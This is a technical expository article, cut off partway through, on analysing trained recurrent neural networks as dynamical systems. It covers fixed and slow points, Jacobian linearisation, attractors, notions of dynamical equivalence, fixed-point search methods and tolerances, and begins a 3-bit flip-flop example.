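# Reverse-engineering trained recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and identifying dynamical mechanisms from experiments

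## Trained networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its next state depends on its present state as well as its input. This suits it to tasks that unfold in time, such as holding a number in memory or weighing evidence as it arrives. Neuroscientists also use RNNs as models of brain circuits. Computation through dynamics is a way of explaining how such a network does its task. It treats the activity of all the units as one point moving through a space under a fixed rule, and describes where the point can rest, which of those resting places attract it, and how inputs push it from one to another.

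A programmer who writes a sorting routine knows how it sorts, but someone who trains an RNN needs to find out how it works. They supply example inputs with the outputs they should produce, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths until the network produces those outputs. Sussillo and Barak pointed out in *Opening the Black Box* (2013) that this procedure specifies the function but not how the network performs it. In *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, Ghazizadeh and Ching trained thousands of RNNs on a single working-memory task and found four distinct dynamical mechanisms among them.

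### The equations

In continuous time, a standard RNN with $N$ units and $I$ inputs obeys

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{N} J_{ik}\, r_k + \sum_{k=1}^{I} B_{ik}\, u_k + b_i, \qquad r_k = h(x_k).$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $r_i = h(x_i)$ is its firing rate. A common choice for $h$ is tanh, which levels off for large values. The weight $J_{ik}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $k$ to unit $i$. The inputs $u_k$ reach unit $i$ with strengths $B_{ik}$, and $b_i$ is a constant bias. The term $-x_i$ is a leak. If a unit has no bias and nothing drives it, the leak reduces its activation to about 37% of the starting value in a time $\tau$. Sussillo and Barak measure time in units of $\tau$, so $\tau$ does not appear in their equation. The output is usually a weighted sum of the firing rates.

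Machine-learning RNNs more often run in discrete steps. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural models, write the general form as a rule that takes the present state and input and returns the next state. For a simple network the rule is

$$x_i(t+1) = h\Big(\sum_k J_{ik}\, x_k(t) + \sum_k B_{ik}\, u_k(t) + b_i\Big),$$

where $t$ now counts steps. The two forms are close relatives, since a computer simulates the continuous equation by taking many short steps.

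### States, fixed points and time constants

The state of the network, $x$, is the list of all $N$ activations at one moment, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. For a given input $u$, the right-hand side of the equation assigns a direction and speed of movement to every state. This assignment is called the flow field, written $dx/dt = F(x,u)$. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a frictionless pendulum, whose state consists of its position and velocity. If an arrow is drawn at each combination of the two, following the arrows from any starting point gives the pendulum's path. A push with a finger is an input that briefly moves the pendulum off this path, after which it follows the arrows from its new state. *Computation through Cortical Dynamics* (Driscoll, Golub and Sussillo, 2018) adds that the input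 must be reasonably constrained, because an unrestricted $u$ could drive the state along any path, and the equation would then explain nothing.

A fixed point is a state $x^*$ at which the movement is zero while the input stays constant. What happens close to it depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the flow field at that point. For the continuous network above it is

$$A = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(-\mathbf{1} + J D\right),$$

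where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of $h$ at each unit's activation. A small displacement $\varepsilon$ from the fixed point then evolves as $d\varepsilon/dt = A\varepsilon$, a linear equation that one can solve completely. An eigenvector of $A$ is a direction along which the displacement only stretches or shrinks, by the factor $e^{\lambda t}$, with $\lambda$ the eigenvalue. A negative real part means decay and a positive one growth. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and their imaginary part gives the speed at which the displacement rotates. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

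A small system that Sussillo and Barak use for illustration allows the whole calculation by hand:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1}{2} - x_2.$$

Both rates are zero at $(0,0)$, $(1,\tfrac12)$ and $(-1,-\tfrac12)$. At the two outer points both eigenvalues equal $-1$, so small displacements decay. At the origin the eigenvalues are about $0.37$ and $-1.37$, so a nearby state approaches the origin along one direction and moves away along another. Its displacement along the second direction grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 2.7 time units, and the side on which it starts determines which outer point it reaches.

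In discrete time, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so $n$ steps multiply it by $\lambda^n$, and it decays only if $|\lambda| < 1$. When $\lambda = 0.99$, the displacement takes about 100 steps to fall to 37% of its size; when $\lambda = 0.5$, it takes about 1.4 steps. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens this memory by about eight steps, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it by about 900. A small error in estimating an eigenvalue near 1 therefore causes a large error in the estimated length of the memory.

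Papers also differ in which matrix's eigenvalues they report. For example, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, by Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, uses linear continuous-time networks and reports the eigenvalues of the weight matrix $J$ before subtracting the leak.

| Matrix | Factor multiplying a displacement | No decay or growth when | Time constant |
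|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, continuous time | $e^{\lambda t}$ | real part of $\lambda$ is 0 | $1/\lvert \mathrm{Re}\,\lambda \rvert$ |
| Jacobian, discrete time | $\lambda^n$ after $n$ steps | magnitude of $\lambda$ is 1 | $-1/\ln\lvert\lambda\rvert$ steps, for decay |
| Weights $J$, linear network in continuous time | $e^{(\lambda-1)t/\tau}$ | real part of $\lambda$ is 1 | $\tau/\lvert 1-\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda \rvert$ |

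In the last convention, a network of units whose individual activity decays in 10 milliseconds can hold a signal for a second if one eigenvalue of $J$ is 0.99.

Fixed points are a good place to begin, partly because of a theorem that *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) sets out. Around any state where the flow is not zero, a smooth change of coordinates turns the motion into parallel straight lines at constant speed, so all such places look alike locally. The theorem covers only a small neighbourhood of each state and does not determine how the neighbourhoods join up. A repeating loop, for example, may pass nowhere near a fixed point, so the text goes too far when it concludes that interesting behaviour occurs only near fixed points. Vyas and colleagues similarly caution that linear approximations tend to hold only locally. A separate section covers the search for fixed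 points.

### Attractors, saddles and chains

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest is a single stable fixed point, or point attractor. A network with two point attractors can remember which way someone turned at the last junction. An input pushes the state towards one of the two, and the state stays there after the input ends, while the flow corrects small disturbances.

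A saddle, such as the origin in the worked example, is stable in some directions and unstable in others. Saddles are suited to choices between two options. Sussillo and Barak describe how a saddle with one unstable direction can gather states from a large volume of state space and then send each to one of two attractors.

To keep looking at a point off to one side, the brain has to hold the eyes at one of a continuous range of angles. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* describes the brainstem circuit responsible, which adds up eye velocity commands into a position command and holds that value when the velocity commands stop. The usual model is a line attractor, a continuous line of stable states with one for each eye position. The network stays at any state on the line and returns to the line if pushed off it. Positive feedback creates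 the line by exactly cancelling the leak, so one eigenvalue of $J$ must equal 1. This requires fine tuning. If the feedback is one per cent too weak, the stored value decays with a time constant of $100\tau$; if it is one per cent too strong, the value grows at the same rate.

A limit cycle is a closed loop to which nearby states return, which makes it a good model of a rhythm such as walking. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its motion, but it has no limit cycle because a push permanently changes the size of its swing. Khona and Fiete note that large networks with strong, non-symmetric connections commonly produce limit cycles or chaotic attractors. On a chaotic attractor, small differences in the state grow until prediction fails.

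Memory does not require an attractor. In a feedforward chain, one activity pattern drives the next and none drives itself, much as a row of people passes a bucket. Take $D$ units in a row, each with leak $\tau$ and each exciting the next with weight 1, and give the first a brief pulse. Unit $k$ then follows

$$z_k(t) = \frac{(t/\tau)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\, e^{-t/\tau},$$

a bump that peaks at $(k-1)\tau$. The sum over all units stays close to its starting value until the activity runs off the end, at a time near $D\tau$. With 100 units and a leak of 10 milliseconds, the chain holds the pulse for about a second, as long as the feedback network above, yet every eigenvalue of $J$ is zero. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) showed that such chains can act as perfect integrators of their inputs. They can also hide inside networks with plenty of feedback connections, because the links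 of the chain may be patterns spread across many units. Qian and colleagues describe the trade-off with line attractors: the chain tolerates errors in its weights better, but its length limits its memory.

The chain is an extreme case of non-normal dynamics, meaning linear dynamics whose eigenvectors are not orthogonal. Activity in such a system can grow temporarily even though every mode decays. If one unit drives a second with weight 10 and both leak with time constant $\tau$, both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are $-1/\tau$. A pulse of size 1 in the first unit still produces activity of about 3.7 in the second at time $\tau$, before all activity dies out. The eigenvalues determine what eventually happens to a displacement, but its transient behavior also depends on the eigenvectors.

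### From designed networks to trained ones

Researchers designed the mechanisms of the first attractor models, so they already knew how the models worked. In Hopfield's 1982 network, a learning rule strengthens connections between units that are active together, which turns chosen activity patterns into point attractors. The network can then recover a whole pattern from a damaged part of it. Models with a continuous range of stable states date from around the same period. Khona and Fiete use the term "inverse problem" for finding connections that produce a desired set of attractors. The theory is unusually complete for networks with symmetric connections, because their state moves so as to lower a single energy function.

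By 2011 several methods could train RNNs to perform demanding tasks, including the echo-state networks of Jaeger and Haas, the FORCE algorithm of Sussillo and Abbott, and the Hessian-free optimisation of Martens and Sutskever. These methods produced working networks whose attractors nobody had chosen. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak proposed treating a trained network as an unknown dynamical system and recovering its mechanism from its fixed points, its slow points (states that change too little to matter during the task) and the linear dynamics around them. A network they trained to hold three bits had the expected eight point attractors. It also had saddles between them, sometimes more than one between the same pair, which designed memory networks lacked.

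Neuroscientists had long disagreed about what single neurons in the motor cortex represent, with some favouring hand velocity and others muscle activity. In a 2020 review, Saurabh Vyas, Matthew Golub, David Sussillo and Krishna Shenoy instead asked what rule generates the changing pattern of activity across the population. On this view, activity before a reach is the starting state from which the pattern for the movement unfolds. They called this programme "computation through neural population dynamics" and described two ways to use RNNs in it. In data modelling, researchers fit an RNN to recorded neural activity, while in task-based modelling they train one on the inputs and outputs of the animal's task. Either way, the RNN's equations serve as a proxy for the circuit, and are informative only to the extent that the RNN works in the same way as the circuit.

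### Four senses in which two networks can be the same

Two networks agree in the weakest sense if they give the same responses to the same inputs. A line attractor and a sufficiently long feedforward chain can both integrate a signal over the length of a trial, and Qian and colleagues built one of each to solve the same task.

A stricter requirement is that the observed trajectories follow the same paths through state space. Even this does not determine the flow field away from those paths. If a state travels around a circle at a steady speed, the same recording could come from a limit cycle, from one of many neutral orbits like a pendulum's, or from a system with a nearby fixed point and a rotating input that drives the state around it. A small push off the circle would distinguish the first two cases, because the state would return to a limit cycle but would stay on a new orbit if the orbits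 were neutral.

The sense that matters most for mechanism is the same flow field up to a change of coordinates, which mathematicians call topological conjugacy. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, explain it as a relabelling of states. Let $f$ and $g$ be the one-step rules of two networks, and let $h$ now stand for a one-to-one map that assigns to each state of the first network a state of the second. The networks are conjugate if

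$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x.$$

Two networks have equivalent dynamics if a map translates states of the first into states of the second, and running the first network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the second. The map and its inverse must also be continuous, and for networks with inputs the same map must work for every input. Godara and colleagues stress that similar-looking trajectories are not enough to show equivalence, because they reflect the shapes that the states trace out and not the rule that produces them. Comparing shapes can therefore miss a real difference between networks or suggest a false one. For example, stretching one axis turns a circle into an ellipse but leaves the rule intact.

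*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) uses a slightly looser relation, topological equivalence, which also allows the two systems to move along corresponding trajectories at different speeds, as long as they move in the same direction. A bifurcation occurs when a gradual change in a weight or a constant input makes the system no longer topologically equivalent to the original, for example because a fixed point disappears.

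Topological conjugacy is too loose for questions about memory, because it can treat systems with different decay rates as equivalent. The systems $dx/dt=-x$ and $dy/dt=-2y$ are conjugate through $y=x^2$ (keeping the sign of $x$), although the second decays twice as fast. Similarly, with no input, a linear feedforward chain is conjugate to a slightly leaky line attractor with the same number of units, because every state in both eventually decays to zero. Requiring the map and its inverse to be smooth rules out these equivalences, since the Jacobians at matching fixed points must then have the same eigenvalues. But smooth conjugacy still does not preserve the size of activity, which depends on the scale of measurement. In the two-unit example of non-normal growth, measuring the second unit on a scale ten times coarser makes the growth disappear. A comparison of mechanisms therefore also has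 to apply the same change of coordinates to the inputs and the readout.

In the strictest sense, two networks are the same only if they have the same weights. An account of mechanism does not need such a strict standard, because renumbering a network's units rearranges its weight matrix without changing how it computes. Weights are also a poor target for experiments. Qian and colleagues call it extremely challenging to infer exact synaptic weights from recorded activity, even if one could record every relevant neuron.

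### The identification problem

A recurring problem in this field is how to establish sameness in the third sense, shared dynamics, from evidence that directly shows only the first two. For an artificial network, this is difficult mostly because it takes a lot of work. Driscoll and colleagues note that the modeller has every parameter, the activity of every unit, and as many trials as desired, including new kinds of trials. The modeller can also place the network in any state, apply any input and compute its next state.

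Brain experiments provide much less information than trained networks. According to Khona and Fiete, a vertebrate microcircuit has between 100 and 10 million cells, and even describing them by their firing rates leaves out ion channels, chemical signals and other variables that may affect what happens next. Current methods record up to tens of thousands of neurons at once, which Qian and colleagues estimate is a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. A pendulum passes its lowest point in both directions, so its position alone doesn't determine where it will move next, and there is no flow field for position alone. Similarly, the activity of a subset of neurons may not determine how that activity will change. Much of the input from other brain regions also goes unmeasured, and changes in that input can look like internal dynamics.

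Training an RNN on the animal's task does not by itself show how the animal's circuit solves it. Driscoll and colleagues warn that such a network is one example of how a circuit could solve the task, and that choices such as the starting weights can profoundly affect which solution emerges. Recordings also cover only the neural states that the animal happens to visit. To test a predicted flow field outside those states, an experimenter must put the neural population into a chosen state and watch how its activity evolves. In 2020, Vyas and colleagues described this degree of control as only beginning to become possible.

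## Finding the fixed and slow points

A modeller knows the flow field $F(x,u)$ of a trained network exactly, and the fixed points are the solutions of $F(x,u)=0$. A network with 1,000 units gives 1,000 nonlinear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which no general formula solves.

Simulation finds only some of the solutions. If the network runs forward until it stops moving, it has reached a stable fixed point. Running it backward in time can lead to a point that is unstable in every direction. Neither method finds saddles. In forward time, any small displacement along a saddle's unstable direction grows, and in backward time the displacements along its stable directions grow instead. Sussillo and Barak therefore search for states where the movement is slow, instead of following the movement. They define

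$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x,u)|^2,$$

which is half the squared speed of the state, the same expression as the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. It is never negative, and it is zero only at fixed points. Every fixed point, saddles included, is therefore a lowest point of $q$. A program that moves downhill on $q$ can settle on a saddle that the network itself would leave.

### The procedure

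1. Choose an input and hold it constant.
2. Run the network on its task and draw a random set of states from its trajectories.
3. Starting from each of these states, minimise $q$ numerically.
4. Accept an end point as a fixed point if $q$ is below a chosen tolerance. Set aside end points where $q$ has a minimum above the tolerance.
5. Merge end points that lie closer together than a chosen distance.
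6. Compute the Jacobian $A$ at each remaining point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Stopping each minimisation as soon as $q$ falls below a looser cut-off collects slow points as well. For step 3, Sussillo and Barak give the optimiser the gradient of $q$, $A^{\top}F$, and the Gauss–Newton approximation to its curvature, $A^{\top}A$. This approximation needs no second derivatives and becomes exact at a fixed point.

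### A two-dimensional example

The small system from the previous section shows each step:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \frac{x_1}{2} - x_2.$$

The second rate is zero only on the line $x_2 = x_1/2$, where the first rate equals $(1-x_1^2)\,x_1/2$. This gives the three fixed points already listed, at $x_1 = 0$, $1$ and $-1$. The function to minimise is

$$q(x) = \tfrac12\Big[(1-x_1^2)^2 x_2^2 + \big(\tfrac{x_1}{2}-x_2\big)^2\Big].$$

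Suppose the search starts at $(0.2, 0.1)$. The rates there are $0.096$ and $0$, so the system moves away from the origin and ends at $(1,\tfrac12)$. A full Gauss–Newton step goes in the opposite direction, to about $(-0.018, -0.009)$, and the next step lands within $0.00002$ of the origin. The value of $q$ falls from $0.0046$ to $0.00004$ and then to $2\times10^{-11}$. From $(0.8, 0.4)$ the same method converges to $(1,\tfrac12)$. Minimisation from these two states therefore finds both the saddle at the origin and the attractor at $(1,\tfrac12)$, whereas simulation from either state would find only the attractor.

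The Jacobian is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1-x_1^2 \\ \tfrac12 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian's eigenvalues at the origin, a saddle, solve $\lambda^2+\lambda-\tfrac12=0$, so $\lambda = (-1\pm\sqrt3)/2$, or about $0.37$ and $-1.37$. Nearby states approach the origin along the eigenvector $(1,-1.37)$ and leave along $(1, 0.37)$, roughly towards the two outer points. At those points the diagonal entries are $-1$ and the upper right entry is zero, so both eigenvalues are $-1$.

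### Minima that are not fixed points

A minimiser stops where the slope $A^{\top}F$ is zero, and this can happen in three ways:

- The speed $F$ is zero, so the state is a fixed point and $q$ has its lowest possible value.
- Every entry of the Jacobian is zero. In a large network this requires a great many derivatives to vanish at once.
- $F$ is not zero, but multiplying it by $A^{\top}$ gives zero. Sussillo and Barak consider this the usual cause of false minima in RNNs. They describe $F$ as a zero eigenvector of the Jacobian, though their formula for the slope requires a zero eigenvector of the transposed Jacobian.

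Some of these minima are informative. Take another of their examples:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2 - \big(x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a\big), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - x_2.$$

For negative $a$, the system has a saddle and a stable fixed point. They merge at $a=0$ and disappear when $a$ is positive, but $q$ still has a minimum of $a^2/4$ at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12+\tfrac a2)$. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost of a fixed point. The Jacobian there has eigenvalue $0$ along $(1,1)$ and $-2$ along $(1,-1)$, though the paper prints $-\sqrt2$ for the second. Trajectories therefore collapse onto one path and drift slowly along it. For small $a$, the passage takes about $2\pi/\sqrt{a}$ time units, or 63 when $a=0.01$. In a task that lasts 10 time units, this ghost would work as well as a fixed point.

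*A ghost mechanism* (2025), which studies sudden improvements during training, identifies ghosts by a Jacobian $A$ with one effectively zero eigenvalue and all others negative. Only the negative eigenvalues are informative, because $A$ must have a zero eigenvalue wherever $A^{\top}F = 0$ and $F \neq 0$. A zero eigenvalue at such a point is therefore not evidence of a long memory.

### When a linear approximation is legitimate

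Near any state $x^*$, the flow field at a displacement $\delta$ is a constant, $F(x^*)$, plus a linear term, $A\delta$, plus a quadratic term and smaller corrections. Sussillo and Barak accept a linear description where the linear term is larger than both of its neighbours:

$$|A\delta| > |F(x^*)|, \qquad |A\delta| > \big|\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} F''(x^*)\,\delta\big|.$$

The left inequality sets the smallest usable displacement, and the right inequality sets the largest. At a fixed point $F(x^*)$ is zero, so the smallest displacement is zero. At a slow point the usable displacements form a shell around $x^*$. If the linear term has size $\lambda|\delta|$ and the quadratic term has size $\tfrac{c}{2}|\delta|^2$, the shell runs from $|F(x^*)|/\lambda$ to $2\lambda/c$, so it exists only if the speed $|F(x^*)|$ is below $2\lambda^2/c$. Along a direction with an eigenvalue near zero, the linear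 term is tiny and the inequalities usually fail. The constant and quadratic terms then determine the movement, as they do along the path through the ghost.

Sussillo and Barak tested the approximation on a network that had to output the average of its last two input pulses. They computed linear systems at 2,000 slow points and replaced the network at each moment with the system nearest the current state, keeping the constant term. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into the older memory slot. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that linear approximations are valid only near true fixed points. The disagreement is partly about time scale. Near a slow point, a linear system with a constant term can predict short-term movement well, but its eigenvalues do not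 determine where the state ends up, because the state drifts away from that point.

For true fixed points, the Hartman–Grobman theorem gives a firmer guarantee. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites it as the theoretical support for the whole method. The theorem applies to hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has zero real part (in continuous time) or magnitude 1 (in discrete time). Near such a point, the nonlinear flow and its linearisation are topologically conjugate, in the sense defined in the previous section, so a saddle of the linear system is a saddle of the network with the same number of unstable directions.

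The theorem does not specify the size of the neighbourhood. *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, a tutorial by Pollock (2020), uses the example $dx/dt=\sin x$. The linearisation at $x=0$ is $dx/dt=x$, which predicts endless exponential growth, but the actual state slows and settles at $\pi$.

A line attractor falls outside the theorem because the eigenvalue along the line is zero. The equations $dx/dt=0$, $dx/dt=-x^3$ and $dx/dt=x^3$ all have the linearisation $dx/dt=0$ at the origin, but the first has a continuous line of fixed points, the second has one stable fixed point and the third has one unstable fixed point. They differ only in their higher-order terms, which the Jacobian does not contain. A trained network usually has only an approximate line, with small but nonzero eigenvalues at a few isolated fixed points. The theorem applies to these points, but only in a neighbourhood of each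 that excludes the other fixed points, so it may cover very little of the line. Smith and colleagues report that non-hyperbolic points have not caused major trouble in practice. To check a particular network, one can simulate it from several places along the line and measure the drift.

### Choosing the starting states

Because $q$ has many local minima, each run finds at most one point, and no number of runs proves the list complete. It is sensible to start from states on the network's trajectories because they lead to the fixed points near which the network operates. These states are less suitable for predicting the effect of an unusual perturbation, which may move the network into a region it never visits during the task. CANNS, a Python library with a fixed-point finder, draws 1,024 states by default and can add random noise to them to widen the search. If a second search with more noise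 finds new points, the first list was incomplete.

The right number of starting points depends on the question. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses only six for each of two rhythms: the rhythm's time-averaged activity and five slightly perturbed copies of it. This works for finding the fixed point that an oscillation circles, but it would miss any fixed point elsewhere.

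Some networks have so many fixed points that different methods return very different lists. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) compared its method with a solver that stops at minima of the speed as well as at fixed points. In one 64-unit network, the directional fiber method found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, and the solver found 476 that the fiber method missed.

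The number of points found also depends on the rule for duplicates. Katz and Reggia treat two points as the same only if every coordinate agrees to within $2^{-21}$ (about $5\times10^{-7}$), whereas CANNS by default merges points less than 0.001 apart. On a line of slow points, the number found isn't meaningful in itself because it depends on the number of starting points and the merging distance.

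### Choosing the tolerance

Published tolerances differ by many orders of magnitude. Sussillo and Barak set the optimiser's tolerance to $10^{-30}$ for two of their networks, but accepted slow points with $q$ as high as $10^{-4}$ in a third. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* requires $q<10^{-10}$, and *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), on networks that classify user requests, requires $q<10^{-8}$. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) keeps the 100 slowest of about 1,000 candidates for its eigenvalue analysis, even if none of them is slow enough to matter.

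Marraffa and colleagues criticise such thresholds as subjective. Converting a threshold into a distance makes it easier to defend. Since the speed is $\sqrt{2q}$, a state with $q=10^{-4}$ moves at about 0.014 per time unit, and at that speed would travel 0.4 in 30 time units, roughly the length of a trial in the averaging task. With $q=10^{-10}$ it would travel 0.0004. The distance travelled during a trial should be small compared with the distance between states that stand for different answers.

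Rounding errors limit how low $q$ can go. In a network of 1,000 units with activations near 1, the limit is roughly $10^{-29}$ in double precision and $10^{-12}$ in single precision. CANNS uses single precision and a tolerance of $10^{-12}$ by default, which is close to this limit. Sussillo and Barak found two points with $q$ around $10^{-21}$ in the averaging network and acknowledged that these might be ghosts rather than true fixed points, but the difference would have no practical effect.

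### Choosing the input and the form of time

A network's fixed points depend on its input. Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for their memory networks, which receive brief pulses and must hold a value between them. They also trained a network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, each specified by a different constant input. For this network, they held the input at each of the 51 values in turn and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. These points do not exist without the input, so searching at zero input would have meant analysing a system that the task never uses.

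In a 100-unit decision network, Marraffa and colleagues found different fixed points depending on the sensory input. With the input off, they found a stable fixed point near the starting state. With a constant input, they found an unstable fixed point between two stable ones, each representing a choice.

For a discrete-time network with update rule $x(t+1)=G(x(t),u)$, the usual function to minimize is $q=\tfrac12|G(x,u)-x|^2$, though some papers omit the factor of one half. If $G$ simulates a continuous network in steps of $\Delta t$, each step moves the state by $\Delta t\,F$, so the discrete $q$ is $(\Delta t)^2$ times the continuous one. With time measured in units of $\tau$, steps of $0.1\tau$ make the discrete $q$ 100 times smaller than the continuous one. The fixed points are the same, but large steps can change their stability. For example, an eigenvalue of $-3/\tau$ in continuous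 time becomes $1-3=-2$ with steps of length $\tau$, so a displacement that should shrink instead doubles and changes sign at every step.

### Where fixed points explain too little

Even a complete list of fixed points can miss dynamics that a network's computation depends on. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) studies a network trained to classify whether a review is positive. The network stores its running estimate along an approximate line attractor, and words such as "awesome" and "bad" move the state along the line. Shuffling the words of each review lowered accuracy by about 4%, so the network also uses word order. This effect comes from words such as "not" and "extremely", which push the state off the line. The state takes 5 to 10 steps to return, and during that time the network responds differently to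 the words that follow. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured this change by computing the input Jacobian (the derivatives of the next state with respect to the input) at the state just after the modifying word instead of at a fixed point.

Fixed points also may not fully explain oscillations. In the sine-wave network, each fixed point has a pair of unstable complex eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matches the required frequency. A linear system with these eigenvalues would oscillate with ever-growing amplitude, but the network's nonlinear terms keep the amplitude constant. The linearisation therefore explains the frequency of the oscillation but not its amplitude. Other oscillating systems have no fixed point. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, constructed one that rotates at a fixed speed and settles at a radius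 of either 1 or 3, and minimising $q$ finds neither of these oscillations.

Fixed-point analysis can also mislead when the input changes over time. For the single unit $dx/dt=-x+u$, a constant input $u$ gives a stable fixed point at $x=u$. If the input is $\sin(10t)$, this point swings between $-1$ and $1$, but the state moves only between about $-0.1$ and $0.1$ because the input reverses before the state can catch up. A correct list of fixed points for each input value would therefore be of little help in predicting where the state goes. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of systems while their input is changing as a possible extension.

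### Software and alternative methods

The standard tool is FixedPointFinder, which Matthew Golub and David Sussillo released in 2018. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page, it works with networks built in PyTorch or TensorFlow, and with any update rule that these libraries can differentiate automatically. The user supplies starting states and inputs, and the program returns the fixed points with their Jacobians. Users don't have to derive the Jacobian by hand for complicated units, but they still have to make the choices described above. Software upgrades in 2022 and 2023 broke the automated tests, although the rest of the code should still work, according to the documentation.

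A **directional fiber** is the set of states at which the velocity is parallel to a chosen direction $c$, so that $F(x)=\alpha c$ for some number $\alpha$. Katz and Reggia follow this curve instead of running many separate searches, and find a fixed point wherever $\alpha$ is zero. In the two-dimensional example, choosing $c=(1,0)$ gives the line $x_2=x_1/2$, which passes through all three fixed points. The method depends less on starting states and does not stop at false minima. Every fixed point lies on every fiber, but a fiber can consist of separate pieces, and following one piece never reaches the others. The search is incomplete in practice, as the 476 points it missed show.

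It is possible to find every fixed point of some networks whose units use the ReLU function, which is zero for negative values and linear for positive ones. Once one specifies which units are on, the network is linear, and a single matrix inversion gives the only candidate fixed point (unless the matrix is singular). The candidate is a fixed point of the original network if it has the specified pattern of active units. A network of $N$ units has up to $2^N$ patterns, far too many to check. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) shows that only a fraction of them can occur when the connections have low rank, meaning that the recurrent input is always a combination of the same few vectors. Its method found all 17 fixed points of one network, while an approximate algorithm with the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some. The method may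 still require too much computation at moderate rank.

**The Jacobian switching linear model** of Smith and colleagues addresses two problems that remain after the fixed points are found. A list of fixed points does not specify which one to linearise around at a given state, and linear predictions drift so far from the real trajectory that earlier work restarted them from the true state at every step. Smith and colleagues train the RNN together with a second network that takes the current state and returns a nearby point $e$ to linearise around. The training penalises movement of the RNN at $e$, which pushes $e$ towards a fixed or slow point. It also penalises differences between the states of the RNN and the linear model. The resulting linear model can run through a whole trial with less error than the standard method makes when predicting one step at a time.

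However, the training can change the network under study. On a three-bit memory task, it produced eight marginally stable fixed points, a different arrangement from that of an ordinarily trained network. The arrangement changed even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinarily trained network. The method is therefore better suited to building an interpretable network than to explaining an existing one.

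**Reduced models on invariant manifolds** extend the analysis beyond the neighbourhood of a fixed point. An invariant manifold is a curve or surface that trajectories starting on it never leave. Marraffa and colleagues start from a known fixed point and select its slowest directions. They then use simulated trajectories to fit the curved surface that continues those directions, along with a polynomial equation for the motion on it. A single equation can have several fixed points or a limit cycle. For a 100-unit sine-wave network, the equation had a limit cycle at 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network. It reproduced the exact path less accurately, with a normalised trajectory error of about 0.5.

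Earlier work described a ring of slow points in a 256-unit network that stores an angle. The reduced model shows a closed loop containing one stable and one unstable fixed point, and the state moves slowly from the unstable point to the stable one along either side. The network therefore stores an angle only until its state has drifted noticeably around the loop. Sussillo and Barak found a similar arrangement in 2013, with two fixed points organising the drift on a plane of slow points. The newer method adds an explicit equation for the drift and needs no cut-off on $q$, but it must start from at least one fixed point.

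None of these searches directly gives the boundary between the regions that lead to different attractors. For ReLU networks, *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) traces it outwards from a saddle, one linear region at a time. Dabholkar and Barak instead train a neural network to represent a function $\psi$ that grows as $e^{\lambda t}$ along every trajectory, with $\lambda$ positive, and is zero on the boundary. For $dx/dt=x-x^3$, which has attractors at $-1$ and $1$, one such function is $x/\sqrt{|1-x^2|}$, which is zero at the boundary point $x=0$. In a three-unit network that stores two bits, they used $\psi$ to choose the direction of a push that moved the state across the boundary. A push of the same size straight towards the other attractor did not move it across.

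## Reading a mechanism from the dynamics and testing it

A search for fixed points returns a list of states, each with a Jacobian. The list becomes an explanation once someone works out what each state does in the task and how inputs move the network between states. That explanation then has to predict results that were not used to build it.

### Memories and saddles in the flip-flop network

The 3-bit flip-flop is the standard example. A network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time and occasionally delivers a brief pulse of $+1$ or $-1$. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its matching input, whatever happens on the other two inputs. Three outputs with two values each give $2^3 = 8$ combinations, so the network needs eight memories.

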